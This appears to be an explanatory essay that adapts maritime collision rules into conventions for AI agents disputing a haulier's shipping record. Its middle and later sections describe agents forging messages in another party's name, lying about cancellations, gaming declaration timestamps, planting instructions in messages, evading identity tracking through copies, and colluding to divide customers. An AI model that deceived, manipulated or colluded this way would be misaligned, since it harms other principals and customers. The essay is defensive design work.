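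The wholesaler's agent should post its withdrawal within a minute, along with its new plan to leave the leeks on the 5 a.m. van. If it gave way silently, the restaurant's agent could not tell whether it had yielded or was just slow, much as a crew might not notice another ship's ten-degree turn. The restaurant's agent must make only the change it declared. If it also doubled the order, the wholesaler's new plan might no longer work.

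Developers could still implement these rules differently, as the makers of ship software do when they define a head-on meeting. One developer might start the minute when its agent posts the declaration, and another when the haulier stamps it. SIPRI found that no framework required or enabled AI companies to test their agents against each other, and suggested neutral environments for such tests.

### If the other agent does nothing

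If no withdrawal appears by 2:11:09, the restaurant's agent signals doubt and may hold back its own change. It must not wait indefinitely, because the haulier finalises the 4 a.m. load at 3 a.m. By 2:30, the agent has to alert someone at the restaurant and ask the haulier to freeze the record. These steps correspond to the stages at which a stand-on ship is first allowed, and later required, to act.

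The restaurant's agent should not respond by overwriting the wholesaler's change. Two agents can keep undoing each other's corrections, just as two ships can cancel out each other's turns. The system for coding agents guards against this by briefly reserving a file for an agent after rejecting its write.

The deadlines also limit stalling. In experiments by Chugh and colleagues, one agent answered promptly but kept making excuses for why its principal could not attend a group meeting. The others booked the meeting in at most 60% of runs, depending on the arrangement. Nobody had told them how many attendees were enough or who could postpone. In the shipment example, an excuse from the wholesaler's agent would not extend the deadline.

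### What the agents may say to each other

Ships use whistle signals to announce a turn under the international rules, but to propose a manoeuvre under the American rules for inland waters. The other crew repeats the signal if it agrees and sounds five blasts if it has doubts. Crews may agree by radio instead, but if they fail to, they must exchange whistle signals, which prevail.

Agents could follow the same order of precedence. They could discuss the leeks in ordinary language, but five codes would prevail over anything else they wrote: "I intend", "I withdraw", "I doubt", "stop" and "finished". "Finished" could help agents end a conversation once they have settled the matter. When Chugh and colleagues had GPT-5.4 agents arrange a meeting between one professor and one student, the two agents exchanged 162 messages on average, mostly because they kept acknowledging each other after the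 booking. In group conversations, agents talked over each other because each began its reply before reading the latest message.

Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", software that manages an agent's dealings with other agents. Its five layers cover identity, reliable and ordered messages, a "personal firewall" that checks messages, shared norms about who may speak next and on what subject, and institutions that investigate misconduct. For valuable tasks, the agents would adopt a contract, a formal protocol that engineers can analyse in advance to see whether the exchange will finish even if an agent stalls. The rules for the shipment could serve as such a contract. The experiments show that agents need something like the harness, but they did not test whether it works.

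"Stop" needs a safeguard against misuse, because an agent that objects to its role could send it to freeze the record. The collision regulations prohibit using distress signals for anything except distress. Similarly, the agents' rule could require a reason with every "stop", and the haulier could charge a principal whose agent repeatedly omitted the reason.

### After the change

In the social harness, each agent keeps a signed, tamper-evident record of the conversation. The haulier would hold a third copy. Both principals would receive a short notice of what changed and which agent gave way.

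The American and Soviet navies could discuss a year's incidents one by one. A haulier might handle thousands of conflicts a night, so its regular review with customers and developers would have to look for patterns, such as one developer's agents always withdrawing at the last second.

### The same encounter with one agent cheating

Now suppose the wholesaler's agent has instructions to get the 4 a.m. van by any means. At 2:10:40 it sends a message in the haulier's name saying that the 5 a.m. van has broken down and the restaurant should withdraw. The signature does not match the haulier's key, so the restaurant's agent rejects the message and logs it.

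The wholesaler's agent then repeats the claim under its own name, this time with a valid signature. Such lies can work. Chugh and colleagues had one agent falsely tell another that an appointment had been cancelled. The deception succeeded in every run when both agents used GPT-5.4, and in 20% to 30% of runs when one used Claude Opus 4.8, though the researchers had refined the attack on GPT-5.4. Some agents acted on the claim even after noting that nobody had verified it. A firewall would check whether the sender had authority over the fact. Only the haulier can cancel its van, so the restaurant's agent checks the haulier's timetable, finds the van still listed and keeps to its plan.

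At 2:11:30 the wholesaler's agent changes the record anyway. If the haulier's system enforces the order of declarations, it rejects the change. If the system only records the order, the change goes through and the leeks are now on the 4 a.m. van, with the restaurant's change due in 37 seconds. The restaurant's agent sees that the version number has changed, sends "stop" and asks the haulier to freeze the record.

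The haulier then has to decide what the record should contain. If it restored the original version, the leeks would go to the north kitchen, and a cheating agent that could not win could still block the other side. It would be better to enter the result both agents would have reached by obeying the rules, which is the 5 a.m. van and the south kitchen. The haulier can work this out from the declarations without judging anyone's motives. To undo the improper change, it needs a way to reverse each write, which Lyu and colleagues' system requires agents' tools to supply in advance.

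The wholesaler's agent could cheat more carefully, without breaking any of these rules, by declaring a change to every shipment at midnight each day so that its declarations always came first. This resembles the boat that repeatedly makes an autonomous ship give way. To prevent it, the haulier could make declarations expire after five minutes, allow each principal only one per record, and charge for declarations that aren't followed by a change. It could also choose at random between declarations stamped in the same second, so that the agent with a slightly faster connection did not always win.

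### Where two agents meet

Two ships have positions whether or not anyone records them, and each crew can take its own bearing. The agents' timestamps exist only because the haulier issues them, and the haulier might favour a large customer. Some hosts are also parties to the dispute, and Perplexity, for example, would be unlikely to accept Amazon's timestamps as neutral.

A host could make favouritism harder by giving each declaration a signed, numbered receipt and publishing the sequence. The host could not then show the two agents different orders or insert a declaration into the sequence later, though it could still delay a declaration before numbering it.

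Conflicts that span several systems are harder to settle. Suppose both agents also need a loading bay that a warehouse owner books on another system, and there the wholesaler declared first. The wholesaler must give way over the van and the restaurant must give way over the bay, but each needs both. At sea, one bearing determines which ship gives way for the whole encounter. The agents would need a further rule about which system's declaration times decide who gives way, and they would have to know it before they met.

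### Copies and new names

Unlike a ship, an AI agent can be copied quickly. The wholesaler could run forty copies of its agent, each with its own declaration, or relaunch an agent with a bad record under a new name. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) calls this "identity fluidity" and lists it as an open challenge.

Hadfield and colleagues propose attaching responsibility to the principal. They want an ID system that tracks which agents descend from which, even after agents split or merge, and that works for agents lasting 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Under such a system, the forty copies would share the wholesaler's single allowance and record of past conduct.

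This works well where the host can turn away unregistered agents. It is weaker against a company that sets up a new subsidiary for every dispute, or a government that works through proxies, as China did with trawlers. It also fails if an agent has no principal. Investigators traced the agents behind a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues warn that future attacks may be harder to attribute.

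### Too fast for people

The crews off Jebel Ali had more than 20 minutes to avoid each other, but software can do damage much faster. SIPRI cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when interactions between trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute fall in the American stock market that cost about $1 trillion. If an agent notified the restaurant's manager at 2:12 a.m., it would be too late to prevent harm that happened at 2:10.

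Agents based on language models are slower than trading algorithms because they must generate text before they act. Lyu and colleagues report that these agents' tasks last from seconds to minutes. The change to the record happens almost instantly, but the haulier can delay it. A two-minute delay is acceptable for leeks, but it could be far too long for an agent defending a network against an attack.

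A delay at the haulier also does not undo an email that the wholesaler's agent has already sent to its driver. Chugh and colleagues point out that agents may take irreversible actions while composing a reply. For such cases, they suggest that an agent start work on a reply only after the group has agreed that it is next to speak. They leave open how much this would slow agents down.

### Messages that change the other agent's mind

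One agent can replace another's orders by hiding text in a message, if the receiving agent's model treats that text as an instruction from its principal. A false whistle signal can mislead another ship's crew but cannot replace their orders. The 1989 American and Soviet rule against harmful interference with command networks (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990) is a precedent for banning such messages.

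A ban would not stop someone determined to cheat, so the restaurant's agent also needs defences. It can let the fixed codes override free text and have a separate model read incoming messages in isolation before they influence its decisions. These defences should reduce manipulation, but neither can detect every lie. If the wholesaler's agent reports that the leeks have spoiled, that agent is authorised to make the claim, and there may be nobody else who can check it that night. Chugh and colleagues accept that agents may identify some deception only afterwards. The restaurant would still be without its leeks, but the log would help it recover its losses.

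### Bargaining

Ships that meet usually want only to get past each other, but a restaurant and a wholesaler also want a better price. Even in the dispute over the van, using the timestamp to decide who gives way can put the burden on the wrong side. The wholesaler gave way and lost $80, when giving way would have cost the restaurant $30.

The agents could do better by trading roles. If the wholesaler paid the restaurant $50 to give way, the wholesaler would save $30 and the restaurant would gain $20. The American inland rules let crews agree on a passage by radio, and the timestamp could similarly apply only when the agents reach no agreement. But early declarations would then be worth money, which would give agents another reason to declare changes they do not need.

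A timestamp offers no sensible default for the price of the leeks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) treats miscoordination and conflict as separate kinds of failure, and conventions are much better suited to miscoordination. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system perfectly aligned with its own organisation can still cause bad outcomes if that organisation's goals clash with other people's. It proposes negotiation systems that look for gains on both sides, but describes this approach as still mostly theoretical. The objection is right that rules of conduct could not determine a fair price, though they could forbid false claims and make offers expire at a known time.

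### Conventions that work against customers

These rules could also help rival wholesalers' agents divide the market. If both wholesalers use the same haulier and their agents can read each other's declarations, each agent learns which restaurants the other supplies. The agents could then apply the rule "the earlier declaration stands" to customers as well as shipments, and not compete for each other's restaurants.

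The haulier could show declarations only to agents that have a legitimate reason to work on the same record. The convention could also exclude prices and the choice of customers. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* adds remedies that people already use against cartels, including sanctions, audits and leniency for participants who report the others.

Notices to principals would help if the agents were colluding against their own firms, for instance by agreeing to skip the log. They would not protect the restaurants from collusion that profits both wholesalers, because neither wholesaler would have a reason to complain. Even an auditor with both wholesalers' logs might not be able to tell whether the agents had colluded. If the agents never compete for the same restaurant, they may have divided the market, or one wholesaler's van may not serve the other's area. The same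 paper lists the line between beneficial cooperation and harmful collusion as an open problem.
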